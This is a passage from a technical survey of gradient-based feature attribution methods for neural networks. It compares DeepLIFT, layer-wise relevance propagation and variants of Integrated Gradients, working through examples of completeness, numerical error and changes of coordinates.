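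The most common version of DeepLIFT uses the Rescale rule. Write Δ for a difference between the two runs, and consider a neuron that computes z = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b and then y = f(z).

1. In the linear step, Δz = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ. The bias is the same in both runs and cancels, so input i contributes wᵢΔxᵢ.
2. In the nonlinear step, z is the only input, so it receives all of Δy. The ratio Δy/Δz is called a multiplier and takes the place of the derivative f′(z).
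3. Input i therefore contributes wᵢΔxᵢ·Δy/Δz to Δy.

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes the linear and nonlinear steps in the same way. The contributions to each neuron sum to Δy. A backward pass from the output applies the rule to every layer, and since no layer changes the total, the contributions of the input features sum to F(x) − F(x′). This argument doesn't use a path or an integral, so it holds even though the multipliers generally aren't the gradient of any function.

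As x goes from 0 to 2 in the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore 1/2, and the feature's attribution is 2·(1/2) = 1, as with IG.

Ancona and colleagues point out that Δy/Δz is the average slope of f between its two arguments. DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of successive layers, whereas IG multiplies the slopes at each point of the line and then averages the products. The results can differ, but in their experiments on image and text classifiers, DeepLIFT usually approximated IG well and took only one backward pass.

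DeepSHAP, introduced in the SHAP paper, uses DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values. With a single baseline, the approximation can be inexact even for one ReLU neuron, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers in that case. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), DeepLIFT and IG both give (4/3, 2/3), while the Shapley values are (3/2, 1/2).

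The Rescale rule covers functions of one variable, so it doesn't define how to split credit for a product between two activations. Ancona and colleagues use the ordinary derivative for multiplications and show that completeness then fails for ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂). Between (0, 0) and (2, 1), for example, the output rises by 1 but the scores are (1, 1), which sum to 2. The failure again follows from Euler's theorem, because a product of two activations has degree 2. In their experiments, DeepLIFT diverged from IG on an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply activations.

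### Relevance propagation: conserving an output value

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backward from the output, but it starts with F(x) instead of F(x) − F(x′). Each neuron passes its relevance, the amount it has received, to the layer below. In the ε-rule, a neuron with relevance r and weighted sum z = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b passes to input i the amount

(wᵢxᵢ/z)·r

Programs add a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Apart from the effect of ε, the fractions sum to 1 if the neuron has no bias, so it passes on all its relevance. If it has a bias b, the fraction b/z of the relevance goes to the bias instead of the features. For the saturated network at x = 2, the hidden ReLU is off and the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias, so the feature receives no relevance.

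For ReLU networks, LRP is equivalent to gradient times input, because a ReLU's output divided by its argument equals its derivative, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first paper on DeepLIFT, showed this equivalence, and Ancona and colleagues proved it by writing LRP as a modified chain rule. LRP is therefore complete for ReLU networks without biases, and with biases its total has the same gap as that of gradient times input.

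With other activation functions, conserving the output value can produce very large scores. Take a sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ with input (1.01, −1). Its argument is 0.01 and its output is about 0.5025, which is 0.0025 above its value at zero. The ε-rule without the stabiliser assigns 101 times the output to x₁ and −100 times the output to x₂, or about 50.8 and −50.3. These scores sum to 0.5025. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives about 0.2525 and −0.25, which sum to 0.0025. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule failed to give meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid activations.

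Other LRP rules change the shares but keep the total, much as a change of path does. The γ-rule in Samek and colleagues' review multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ when it computes the fractions. For ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), the shares are (2, −1) when γ = 0 and (4/3, −1/3) when γ = 1.

### Two networks for the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. They reason that ratios of differences, unlike derivatives, don't obey the chain rule. But the formula they give has a single intermediate quantity, so the intermediate difference cancels and the chain rule holds. The chain rule fails only when several quantities combine inside a nonlinear function.

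Their counterexample has this structure. The networks

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

agree on all inputs. Between (0, 0) and (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. The formulas above give these scores:

| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| IG | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, ε-rule | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
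| LRP with the bias left out of the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule is not implementation invariant, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to list it as such. Whether LRP is implementation invariant depends on the rule. The ε-rule gives the same scores for both networks because it equals gradient times input, but the scores sum to 2 instead of 1. Leaving the bias out of the denominator distributes its share among the inputs and makes the scores sum to 1, but they then depend on whether the network subtracts 1 before or after the first ReLU.

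The same thing happens with x₁²·x₂ if we give DeepLIFT a complete rule for products, in which each factor's contribution is its own change times the average of the other factor's two values. The shares sum to 1 either way, but they are (1/2, 1/2) if the network computes (x₁·x₁)·x₂ and (3/4, 1/4) if it computes x₁·(x₁·x₂).

Sundararajan and colleagues worry that training could reach either of two equivalent sets of weights by chance, and that the explanation would depend on which one it reached. Samek and colleagues see using a network's structure as an advantage. They interpret the γ-rule as a smoothed chain rule that reduces gradient noise in a single backward pass. In their tests on VGG-16, an image classifier, LRP produced 204 explanations per second and IG produced 5.8. They also found that LRP performed better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which they attribute to VGG-16's simpler layer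 structure. This comparison doesn't answer the objection, because the two networks compute different functions. Someone who wants to know how a particular network reaches its output may accept the dependence on structure, but it is harder to justify for someone who cares only about the function.

### Comparison of the methods

The last column gives one axiom that each method can violate.

| Method | What the scores sum to | Path or rule | Axiom that fails |
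|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | k·F(x) if F has degree k; in ReLU networks, F(x) minus the bias terms | Gradient at the input only | Completeness |
| IG | F(x) − F(x′) | Straight line | Demand monotonicity |
| Shapley value with a baseline | F(x) − F(x′) | Average over all axis-parallel orders | Proportionality |
| Shapley value with conditional averages | F(x) minus the average output | Average over data that match the present features | Dummy |
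| Occlusion | No fixed total | Each feature removed alone | Completeness |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | F(x) − F(x′), if the network multiplies no activations | Average slope at each nonlinearity | Implementation invariance |
| LRP, ε-rule | F(x) minus the relevance left with biases | Relevance divided in proportion to weighted activations | Completeness |

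## Averaged baselines, reweighted gradients and finite steps

IG uses one baseline, weights every point on the line equally and, on a computer, replaces the integral with a finite sum. Researchers have changed each of these choices, and some of the changes alter what the attributions add up to. If the baselines come from a distribution, the attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. With unequal weights, they generally don't add up to F(x) − F(x′), regardless of the number of steps. Using a finite number of steps adds a numerical error, which shrinks as the steps get smaller.

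### Baselines drawn from a distribution

Some inputs have no obvious neutral value. In *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, Lelièvre and Chen (2024) study brain scans, where activity is rarely zero even at rest. They draw baselines at random from the dataset, compute IG from each one and average the results.

The total follows from ordinary completeness. For each baseline X′ the shares sum to F(x) − F(X′), and F(x) is the same every time, so

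Σᵢ E[IGᵢ(x, X′)] = E[F(x) − F(X′)] = F(x) − E[F(X′)]

where E denotes the average over baselines. For x₁²·x₂ and input (1, 1), suppose the baseline is equally likely to be any corner of the unit square:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/4 | 5/12 | 1/3 |

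The average shares sum to 3/4, which is the output at the input (1) minus the average output at the baselines (1/4). Using the centre of the square, (1/2, 1/2), as the only baseline would give a total of 7/8, because the output there is 1/8.

Lundstrom and colleagues restate the other axioms for random baselines. For example, non-decreasing positivity now rules out negative shares only if F never decreases on the way from any possible baseline to the input. Averaged IG satisfies the restated axioms.

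Averaging is expensive if each baseline needs its own integral. Lelièvre and Chen use 32 baselines with 32 steps each, or 1,024 gradients per input. Expected gradients, a method from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), treats the integral over the line as another average:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − X′ᵢ) · (∂F/∂xᵢ)(X′ + α(x − X′))]

Here the average runs over baselines X′ from the data and positions α between 0 and 1. Each random sample pairs one baseline with one position, so it takes only one gradient. The paper uses the method during training, with a penalty that steers the model towards attributions with desired properties. This requires computing new attributions throughout training, and the paper reports a tenfold gain in efficiency over earlier approaches.

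Expected gradients is complete only on average. For x₁²·x₂ with the baseline fixed at (0, 0), the shares from a single draw sum to 3α², which ranges from 0 to 3. The average sum over m draws has a standard deviation of √(0.8/m) around the correct total, or about 0.09 for 100 draws.

Lelièvre and Chen also use completeness to summarise a whole dataset. They multiply each input's shares by the deviation of the true value y from its mean, average the products over the dataset, and divide by the standard deviations of y and F. The results sum to the correlation between the model's predictions and the true values. The average baseline output drops out because the deviations of y average to zero. In one experiment, a network predicted an image's contrast from brain activity with a correlation of 0.56. The method attributed a positive part of this correlation to V1, the first visual area of the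 cortex, and negative parts to the next two areas, V2 and V3. Lelièvre and Chen suggest that the network uses V2 and V3 to correct overestimates from V1.

### Paths through distributions of inputs

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, average over inputs at every point of the path. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts with a broad distribution of inputs and gradually narrows it around the input under study. It attributes changes in the average output

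G(θ) = E[F(z)], with z drawn from the distribution q_θ

where θ lists the parameters of the distribution. Each feature has its own parameters and receives the part of the integral that comes from changes in them. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the shares sum to the average output under the final distribution minus the average output under the first.

For images, each colour value of each pixel has its own normal distribution. It starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in the classifier's normalised units, and ends with a mean equal to the image's value and a standard deviation of 0.25. For tabular data, the distributions cover values that occur in the dataset. The path starts at 99% of each feature's entropy, a measure of how spread out its values are, and ends at 5%. Neither path ends exactly at the input, so the shares don't sum to the difference between F(x) and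 a starting value, which Murphy and Shrestha list as a limitation.

The function x₁²·x₂ shows the difference. If both features are normal with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviation s, the average output is (m₁² + s²)·m₂. With the image settings and input (1, 1), this average goes from 0 to 1.0625. If the means rise and s falls at constant rates, the shares are about 0.29 for x₁ and 0.77 for x₂, almost the reverse of IG's 2/3 and 1/3. Random variation makes the average of x₁² positive from the start, so raising the mean of x₂ immediately increases the average output. Reducing the standard deviation of x₁ lowers the average output, which reduces x₁'s share.

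Averaging also makes the method usable for decision trees, for which IG gives attributions of zero everywhere. Although a tree's output changes in jumps, its average output changes smoothly with the probabilities of the feature values. The tabular version therefore needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

Murphy and Shrestha tested the image version on 1,000 photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier. They restored or removed pixels in order of attribution and measured the effect on the class score. When they ranked pixels by positive attribution, Reveal-IG scored 0.234, compared with 0.104 for Guided IG and 0.076 for IG. When they ignored signs, it scored 0.196, about the same as the 0.199 of Blur-IG, whose path gradually sharpens a blurred image. Reducing the final standard deviation to 1/256 brought the endpoint close to the actual image but lowered the positive-attribution score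 to 0.124. The better results thus came from attributions whose total differs from the usual one. The method took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.165 seconds for IG.

### Weighting the gradients

Another modification multiplies the gradient at position α on the straight line by a weight g(α):

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ g(α)·(∂F/∂xᵢ)(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Let h(α) be the derivative of the output along the line. The integral of h is F(x) − F(x′), so the completeness residual is

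∫₀¹ (g(α) − 1)·h(α) dα

The shares are complete for every F only if g equals 1 almost everywhere. A model's output can rise at an almost constant rate within any chosen interval of the line and stay flat elsewhere, so g must average 1 over every interval. For a single F, the integral only has to be zero, and its positive and negative parts can cancel.

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, give the same formula with the opposite sign but wrongly conclude that the shares are complete if and only if g is 1 everywhere or h is nonzero only where g is 1. Either condition is sufficient, but the shares can also be complete when neither holds. For example, the weight g(α) = 2α equals 1 only at the midpoint. For a linear model, h is constant, so the low weights in the first half of the line and the high weights in the second half cancel, and the sum is correct.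 For x₁²·x₂, h(α) is 3α², which is largest where the weights are highest, so the shares are 1 and 1/2 and sum to 1.5 instead of 1.

Conversely, the weight 4α/3 gives the correct shares of 2/3 and 1/3 for x₁²·x₂, but only two thirds of the change for a linear model.

#### Baselines sampled from the path

The paper's own method draws random baselines from the line between x′ and x, computes IG from each and averages the results. IG from a baseline at position s integrates gradients only between s and 1. The gradient at α therefore contributes only for baselines before α, whose fraction is the cumulative distribution function G(α). Kamalov and colleagues prove that the average equals a single integral with weight g = G.

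If the baselines are spread evenly, the weight is α. The shares for x₁²·x₂ are then 1/2 and 1/4, which sum to 3/4. This agrees with the rule for random baselines, because the output at position α is α³, which averages 1/4 over the line, and 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. As Kamalov and colleagues acknowledge, the method satisfies this version of completeness but not the standard one.

The single integral saves computation because the error of a weighted sum over m evenly spaced points decreases as 1/m for smooth models, whereas the error from sampling m random baselines decreases as 1/√m.

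The paper also claims that the method is less sensitive to noise. If independent noise is added to the gradient at each point, the variance of a share is proportional to the integral of g², which is 1 for IG and 1/3 for the weight α. Simulations with linear, quadratic and sigmoidal functions gave variance ratios between 0.334 and 0.339.

However, part of this reduction comes from making the shares smaller. For a linear model, the weight α halves every share, and dividing the IG shares by 2 would alone reduce the variance to 1/4. Relative to the squared size of the shares, the method's variance is 4/3 that of IG. For x₁²·x₂, the shares shrink only to 3/4 of their IG values, and the relative variance falls to 16/27, or about 0.59, that of IG. The weight thus reduces relative noise if the output changes mainly near the input, but can increase it otherwise. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* found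 that image classifiers often saturate early on the line, where the weight α would suppress the gradients. The experiments in the method's paper don't include a neural network.

### Dividing each step by squared gradients

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, change how each step of the numerical sum divides its credit. IDGI stands for Important Direction Gradient Integration. At each step from a point xⱼ to the next point xⱼ₊₁ on a path, the method

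1. computes the actual change in output, d = F(xⱼ₊₁) − F(xⱼ);
2. computes the gradient v at xⱼ;
3. gives feature i the amount d·vᵢ²/(v₁² + … + vₙ²).

Yang and colleagues argue that moving at right angles to the gradient doesn't change the output, so attributions from that part of the step are noise. The fractions in the third step sum to 1, so each step distributes exactly d. The changes add up to F(x) − F(x′) for any number of steps, including one.

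This requires a nonzero gradient at the start of every step. In the running example, the gradient of x₁²·x₂ is zero at (0, 0), so the fractions in the first step are 0/0. With 10 steps, a program that skips the first one distributes 0.999 instead of 1. Elsewhere on the diagonal, the gradient points in the direction (2, 1), so x₁ gets 4/5 of each step and x₂ gets 1/5.

Attributions can sum to the exact total even when the individual shares are inaccurate. Consider F = x₁² + x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The features don't interact, so every path method gives each of them 1. IDGI's shares also sum to 2 for any number of steps, but they are split differently. With one step, IDGI uses the baseline gradient, (0, 1), and gives shares of 0 and 2. With many steps, the shares approach 1.04 and 0.96.

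IDGI also violates linearity. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), it gives shares of (1, 0) for the function x₁ and (0, 1) for x₂, so linearity would require (2, 1) for 2x₁ + x₂. The squared derivatives of 2x₁ + x₂ are 4 and 1, so IDGI divides the change of 3 into 2.4 and 0.6. If the input is (1, 0), IDGI gives x₂ a share of 0.4 even though x₂ equals its baseline. A monotone path method would give x₂ a share of zero, because x₂ does not change along the path.

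Yang and colleagues acknowledge that linearity fails but consider this unimportant because users usually explain complex nonlinear networks, not linear combinations of models. Ensembles that average the outputs of several networks are a common exception.

In the IDGI paper's experiments, IDGI improved attributions from IG, Guided IG and Blur-IG on all eleven image classifiers. One test adds pixels to a blank image in order of attribution and measures how quickly the predicted probability rises. For ResNet50V2, IDGI raised the score with the IG path from 0.338 to 0.431. The test uses only the order of the pixels, so the higher score is evidence that IDGI ranks them better, but not that its attribution values divide the output correctly.

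### The error from a finite number of steps

An ordinary IG program divides the line into m equal pieces and evaluates the gradient once in each. For x₁²·x₂, the derivative along the line is 3t², whose integral is 1. The choice of points in each piece has a large effect on the error:

| Points used | Sum with 10 steps | Residual with m steps |
|---|---|---|
| Left endpoints | 0.855 | −3/(2m) + 1/(2m²) |
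| Right endpoints | 1.155 | 3/(2m) + 1/(2m²) |
| Midpoints | 0.9975 | −1/(4m²) |

The derivative rises along the line, so the right endpoints use the highest value in each piece and give too large a sum. For smooth functions, the error of this rule is close to (h(1) − h(0))/(2m), so doubling the number of steps halves it. With midpoints, doubling the steps divides the error by about 4. Coming within 5% of the correct total here takes 31 steps with right endpoints and 3 with midpoints. Both rules use one gradient per step.

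For the midpoint rule, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the standard bound

|error| ≤ max|h″|/(24m²)

In the running example h″ is 6, and with 10 steps the bound is 0.0025, which is exactly the error in the table. The paper also measured the error of the shares on a function with a known answer, and found that it fell from 0.4% with 5 steps to about 0.0001% with 300. The paper uses 30 steps by default because the error, about 0.01%, is much smaller than the random variation between samples.

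The midpoint rule loses this advantage in ReLU networks because the derivative along the line jumps when a ReLU switches on or off. The rule can misplace each jump by up to half a step, so the error generally decreases only as 1/m.

A similar limit applies to left endpoints on curved paths. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) shows that the residual is at most a constant times the sum of the squared step lengths if the second derivatives of F are bounded in the region the path visits. With m equal steps, this sum is proportional to 1/m.

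The 2017 recommendation of 20 to 300 steps is still typical for images. Yang and colleagues used 200, and Murphy and Shrestha computed IG with 50, using Gauss–Legendre quadrature. This method spaces and weights m points so that they integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly, and two points are therefore enough for 3t².

Language models may need more steps. *XU-RS* (2026), which uses IG to explain a measure of a language model's uncertainty, compared prompts with 128 references. It used 512 steps for 123 of the references and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradients. Using 2,048 steps for every reference would have taken 262,144 gradients. Nobody ran that calculation, so the accuracy lost by using fewer steps is unknown.

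### Residuals in Causal Integrated Gradients

*Causal Integrated Gradients* adds another source of numerical error. The method needs a graph showing which features cause which others, and it fits a model that predicts each feature from its causes. It then divides each feature's movement along the straight line into the part this model predicts and a remainder. It attributes the predicted part to the causes and the remainder to the feature itself.

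Suppose x₁ causes x₂, and raising x₁ by 1 raises x₂ by a. On the diagonal, both features move at speed 1, so x₁ accounts for a fraction a of x₂'s movement. For x₁²·x₂, IG's share of 1/3 for x₂ is divided accordingly, and the shares become

- x₁: 2/3 + a/3
- x₂: 1/3 − a/3

If a is 1/2, they are 5/6 and 1/6.

The program has no formula for the speed of the remainder, so it estimates the speed from the difference between successive points. In a synthetic benchmark with 100 steps and between 100 and 1,000 features, the average residual was 0.14% to 0.20% of the change in output. IG's residual was below 0.00001%, but this is weak evidence about IG in general because the benchmark's model was a linear regression, for which IG is exact with a single step, so only rounding errors remained.

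A second experiment used a neural network that predicts whether a cell was exposed to interferon, a protein involved in immune responses. The median absolute residual was 0.0675 for the causal method, about 20 times the 0.0033 for IG. The paper attributes part of the larger error on real data to the model that predicts features from their causes. If that model fits poorly, the remainder may not vary smoothly along the line.

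In the synthetic benchmark, doubling the number of steps roughly halved the residual. The causal version of expected gradients ranked features less accurately than the single-baseline version when both used the same number of gradients. It used more baselines but fewer points on each line, so the differences between successive points were less accurate.

### What a small residual verifies

For IG, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the size of the residual equals the numerical error in the integral of the summed derivative. A small residual therefore means the program computed the total accurately. If the residual doesn't shrink as the number of steps increases, the cause is something else, such as unequal weights, a jump in the model or an altered backward pass. For example, with baselines spread evenly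 along the line, the total for x₁²·x₂ approaches 3/4 instead of 1 as the number of steps increases.

But errors in the individual shares can cancel. For F = x₁² − x₂² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the exact shares are 1 and −1, but a right-endpoint sum with 10 steps gives 1.1 and −1.1. Both shares are wrong by 10%, yet the residual is zero, as it would be for any number of steps.

Rescaling the shares to force the correct total can also introduce errors. For x₁² + x₂, 10 right endpoints give 1.1 for x₁ and the exact value, 1, for x₂. Multiplying both by 2/2.1 corrects the total but changes x₂'s share to 0.95.

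It is therefore worth checking whether the shares themselves change when the number of steps increases. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which attributes a change in output to pathways through a network, did this for 1,012 images of the digit 3. With 8 steps, the residual was already below 1% of the change in output, but the paper used 64 steps and compared the results with those from 512. For the vast majority of images, the two lists of most important pathways overlapped by more than 90%.

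The residual also does not test the assumptions behind a causal attribution. In the example with x₁ causing x₂, the shares sum to 1 for every value of a, including wrong ones. *Causal Integrated Gradients* proves completeness for any causal graph and any differentiable model of the causes. The method performed worse when the paper removed or reversed edges in the graph, but a user cannot detect such mistakes from the sum.

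## Attribution under a change of coordinates and on a Riemannian manifold

The total change in a model's output along a path doesn't depend on the coordinates or on how one measures lengths and angles. Dividing that total into shares requires a choice of coordinates or directions, so a user can split one prediction among time points, frequencies or hidden units and get different parts with the same sum. Riemannian Integrated Gradients extends the division to curved spaces, where a direction at one point has no automatic counterpart at another.

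### The differential and the gradient vector

Machine-learning papers usually call the list of partial derivatives of F the gradient. In geometry, that list represents the differential dF, while the gradient is a vector that points in the direction in which F rises most per unit of length. The gradient therefore depends on how one measures length.

*Objectivity in continuum mechanics, an introduction* (2023) gives the example of an English observer who measures in feet and a French observer who measures in metres. Both find the same differential for a function, because its change between two nearby points doesn't depend on the unit of length, but they find different gradients. In some spaces, such as those of thermodynamics, no inner product is meaningful, so the differential exists but a gradient doesn't. A table of ages and incomes has the same problem, since nothing determines how many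 dollars of income equal the same distance as one year of age.

A Riemannian metric fills this gap by defining an inner product at each point, represented by a matrix G. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) gives the general formula, in which the gradient is G⁻¹ times the list of partial derivatives. For x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1), the partial derivatives are 2 and 1, and the ordinary Euclidean metric gives the gradient (2, 1). If a unit step in x₂ has length 2 instead, G has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, and the gradient is (2, 1/4). The inner product of this vector with a displacement (u₁, u₂) is 2u₁ + 4·(1/4)·u₂ = 2u₁ + u₂, the same as under the Euclidean metric, because the G in the inner product cancels the G⁻¹ in the gradient.

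Surace and colleagues compare the situation to a mountaineer who plans a route at right angles to the contour lines on a map. If a hotelier supplies a sheared map, the mountaineer picks a different route. But any route from the hotel to the summit gains the same height, whichever map the mountaineer uses.

Completeness depends only on the change in F, which is the integral of dF along the path. It can fail if a program uses the metric to compute the gradient but not to take the gradient's inner product with the displacement. For example, multiplying the gradient (2x₁x₂, x₁²/4) by the ordinary displacement and integrating along the diagonal gives 2/3 + 1/12 = 3/4 instead of 1. According to *Practical Riemannian Neural Networks* (2016), using the partial derivatives as a gradient assumes that the current basis is orthonormal, meaning that its axes have unit length and are at right angles. This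 assumption affects gradient descent, which moves in the direction opposite to the gradient, but not a path integral, which only adds up dF.

### Shares belong to a coordinate system

In new coordinates z, the same differential is

dF = (∂F/∂z₁) dz₁ + … + (∂F/∂zₙ) dzₙ

A change of coordinates preserves the sum of the attributions but can change the individual terms. If each new coordinate depends on only one old coordinate, as in a change of units, the terms also stay the same along any given curve.

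Mixing the features changes the attributions. Let z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂, so that x₁²·x₂ becomes z₁²·(z₂ − z₁). The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) becomes (t, 2t), and both partial derivatives along it equal t². The shares are therefore 1/3 for z₁ and 2/3 for z₂. The first coordinate is the same quantity as before, but its share falls from 2/3 to 1/3 because ∂F/∂x₁ measures the effect of raising x₁ while x₂ stays fixed, whereas ∂F/∂z₁ measures the effect of raising x₁ while the sum stays fixed, which means lowering x₂.

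*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) finds the same distinction for a network's weights. One experiment rescales the weights to give the raw gradient scores prescribed values without flipping any prediction. Scores that multiply a weight by its derivative don't change under this kind of rescaling because the factors cancel, but they don't cancel for general mixtures of the weights. Gradients with respect to the inputs don't change when the weights' coordinates do, because the function stays the same.

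A nonlinear change of coordinates also bends straight lines. With z₁ = x₁² and z₂ = x₂, the running example becomes z₁·z₂, and the straight line in z gives each coordinate 1/2. In the original features, this line is the curve (t, t²), which also gives shares of 1/2, so the attributions change only because the path does.

### Frequencies instead of time points

Kechris and colleagues use a change of coordinates to explain models of time series. A doctor can learn little from a single time point of a pulse signal, but one of the signal's frequencies can be the heart rate. Let T be the Fourier transform, which represents a signal as a sum of waves with one coefficient per frequency. The function F∘T⁻¹ rebuilds the signal from these coefficients and runs the model on it. Applying IG to this function gives each frequency a share. The function equals F(x) at T(x) and F(x′) at T(x′), so the shares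 sum to F(x) − F(x′).

In the running example, x₁ and x₂ can be read as two successive samples of a signal. The Fourier coefficients are (x₁ + x₂)/√2 for the constant part and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 for the alternating part. The input (1, 1) is constant, so its coefficients are √2 and 0. The constant part gets a share of 1 and the alternating part gets 0, compared with 2/3 and 1/3 for the two time points.

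Longer signals have complex coefficients pₖ + i·qₖ, which record both the size and the timing of each wave. Kechris and colleagues treat the real and imaginary parts as two real coordinates and add their shares:

Aₖ = ∫₀¹ [(∂F/∂pₖ)·pₖ′(t) + (∂F/∂qₖ)·qₖ′(t)] dt

This is an ordinary path method with some of its shares grouped, so it remains complete.

They check the result on a network they can solve by hand, with one convolutional filter, a ReLU and an average over time. If the signal is a wave of amplitude a and the filter multiplies its amplitude by b, the output is a·b/π. With a zero baseline, that wave's frequency is attributed the whole output. The time-domain attribution highlights points at regular intervals, which makes the filter's role much harder to see.

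In a larger test, a network estimated heart rates from a wrist sensor. For one recording where the error was 0.93 beats per minute, the attribution highlighted the heart rate and its second harmonic. For another, where the error was 26.78, it highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. Kechris and colleagues then deleted or kept the 3.125% of features with the highest shares and measured how far the estimate moved, in beats per minute:

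| Features selected | Deleting them | Keeping only them |
|---|---|---|
| Top frequencies | 66.39 | 37.98 |
| Top time points | 10.13 | 94.58 |
| Random frequencies | 8.53 | 123.71 |

The random frequencies are a useful control because they show that the ranking matters, not just the switch to frequencies. The comparison with time points is less direct because a wave extends over the whole recording, so deleting a few time points barely changes it, however well an attribution ranks them. The test supports frequencies as units of explanation for this task, but it doesn't show that the time-domain shares are wrong.

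The method requires a differentiable transform with a differentiable inverse. A linear transform, such as the Fourier transform, keeps straight lines straight. The cepstrum, another option in the paper, takes a logarithm between two Fourier transforms, so a straight line in the cepstral domain is a curve in the original signal space. The cepstrum of the zero signal is undefined because it requires the logarithm of zero, so the user has to find another baseline. Kechris and colleagues warn that a badly chosen domain can produce clean-looking but misleading explanations. Checking the sum of the attributions does not detect this problem, because the sum is correct in every domain.

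### Hidden units instead of inputs

A hidden layer offers another way to divide the same total. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden unit h as the part of IG that flows through it. For input feature i, this is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)·(∂h/∂xᵢ) dt

taken along the straight line from x′ to x. Adding up over the features gives the unit's total conductance. By the chain rule, adding up over the units of the layer gives back the IG share of feature i.

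Suppose a network computes x₁²·x₂ by multiplying two hidden units, h₁ = x₁·x₂ and h₂ = x₁. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the conductances are:

| | Through x₁ | Through x₂ | Total for the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = x₁·x₂ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| h₂ = x₁ | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| IG share of the feature | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Unlike a change of coordinates, this doesn't require an inverse, and the layer can have more or fewer units than there are features. It does require every route from input to output to pass through the layer. If a skip connection bypasses the layer, the units' conductances omit that connection's contribution.

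Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, prove that total conductance is a path method along the curve that the layer's activations trace. In the example, that curve is (t², t). A straight line between the same two activation vectors would instead give each unit 1/2. Anyone who reports "Integrated Gradients of a hidden layer" should therefore say which space contains the straight line.

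The proof also gives a faster way to compute conductance. A program can multiply ∂F/∂h at each step by the actual change in the activation, without differentiating the unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues did not have this shortcut and limited one of their tests to 100 images because the computation scaled badly.

"How Important Is a Neuron?" compares conductance with internal influence, an earlier measure that integrates ∂F/∂h along the straight-line path but leaves out the change in h. If a hidden unit computes h = −x and the network outputs h, the output falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1. Conductance gives the unit −1, which matches the change in output, while internal influence gives it +1. Internal influence also depends on the unit's scale. Doubling the activation and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's function unchanged but halves the unit's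 internal influence. Conductance stays the same because the change in h doubles as ∂F/∂h halves.

The experimental evidence for conductance is mixed. Dhamdhere and colleagues trained classifiers on a few filters from an image network. With five filters chosen by conductance, accuracy averaged 68.85% over four tasks, compared with 56.94% for five chosen by activation times gradient. But when they removed filters one at a time, the fall in output correlated more strongly with activation times gradient (0.92) than with conductance (0.79). They argue that this test favours the gradient because removing a single filter resembles taking a derivative.

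Shrikumar and colleagues reset the 10% of units that had moved furthest from their baseline activations in a digit classifier, then compared the change in output with the sum of those units' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.5 for conductance and 145.7 for DeepLIFT with its default settings. Both methods are complete, but completeness only guarantees that the scores sum to the change in output when the whole layer is reset. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) still prefers hidden-unit integrated gradients to activation times gradient for finding groups of units that contribute together, because the integrated gradients scores sum to the change in output.

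### Directions on a curved space

*Riemannian Integrated Gradients* (Costanza and Simpson, 2025) extends IG to data on a manifold, a space that looks flat up close but can curve overall, such as the surface of a sphere. The velocities at a point p of all paths through p form a vector space called the tangent space at p. For the sphere, we can picture this as the plane that touches the surface at p. A Riemannian metric g gives each tangent space its own inner product.

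One set of coordinates may not cover the whole manifold. On a sphere, for example, longitude is undefined at the poles. Costanza and Simpson therefore divide the total among the directions of an orthonormal basis u₁, …, uₙ, which the user chooses for the tangent space at the input p.

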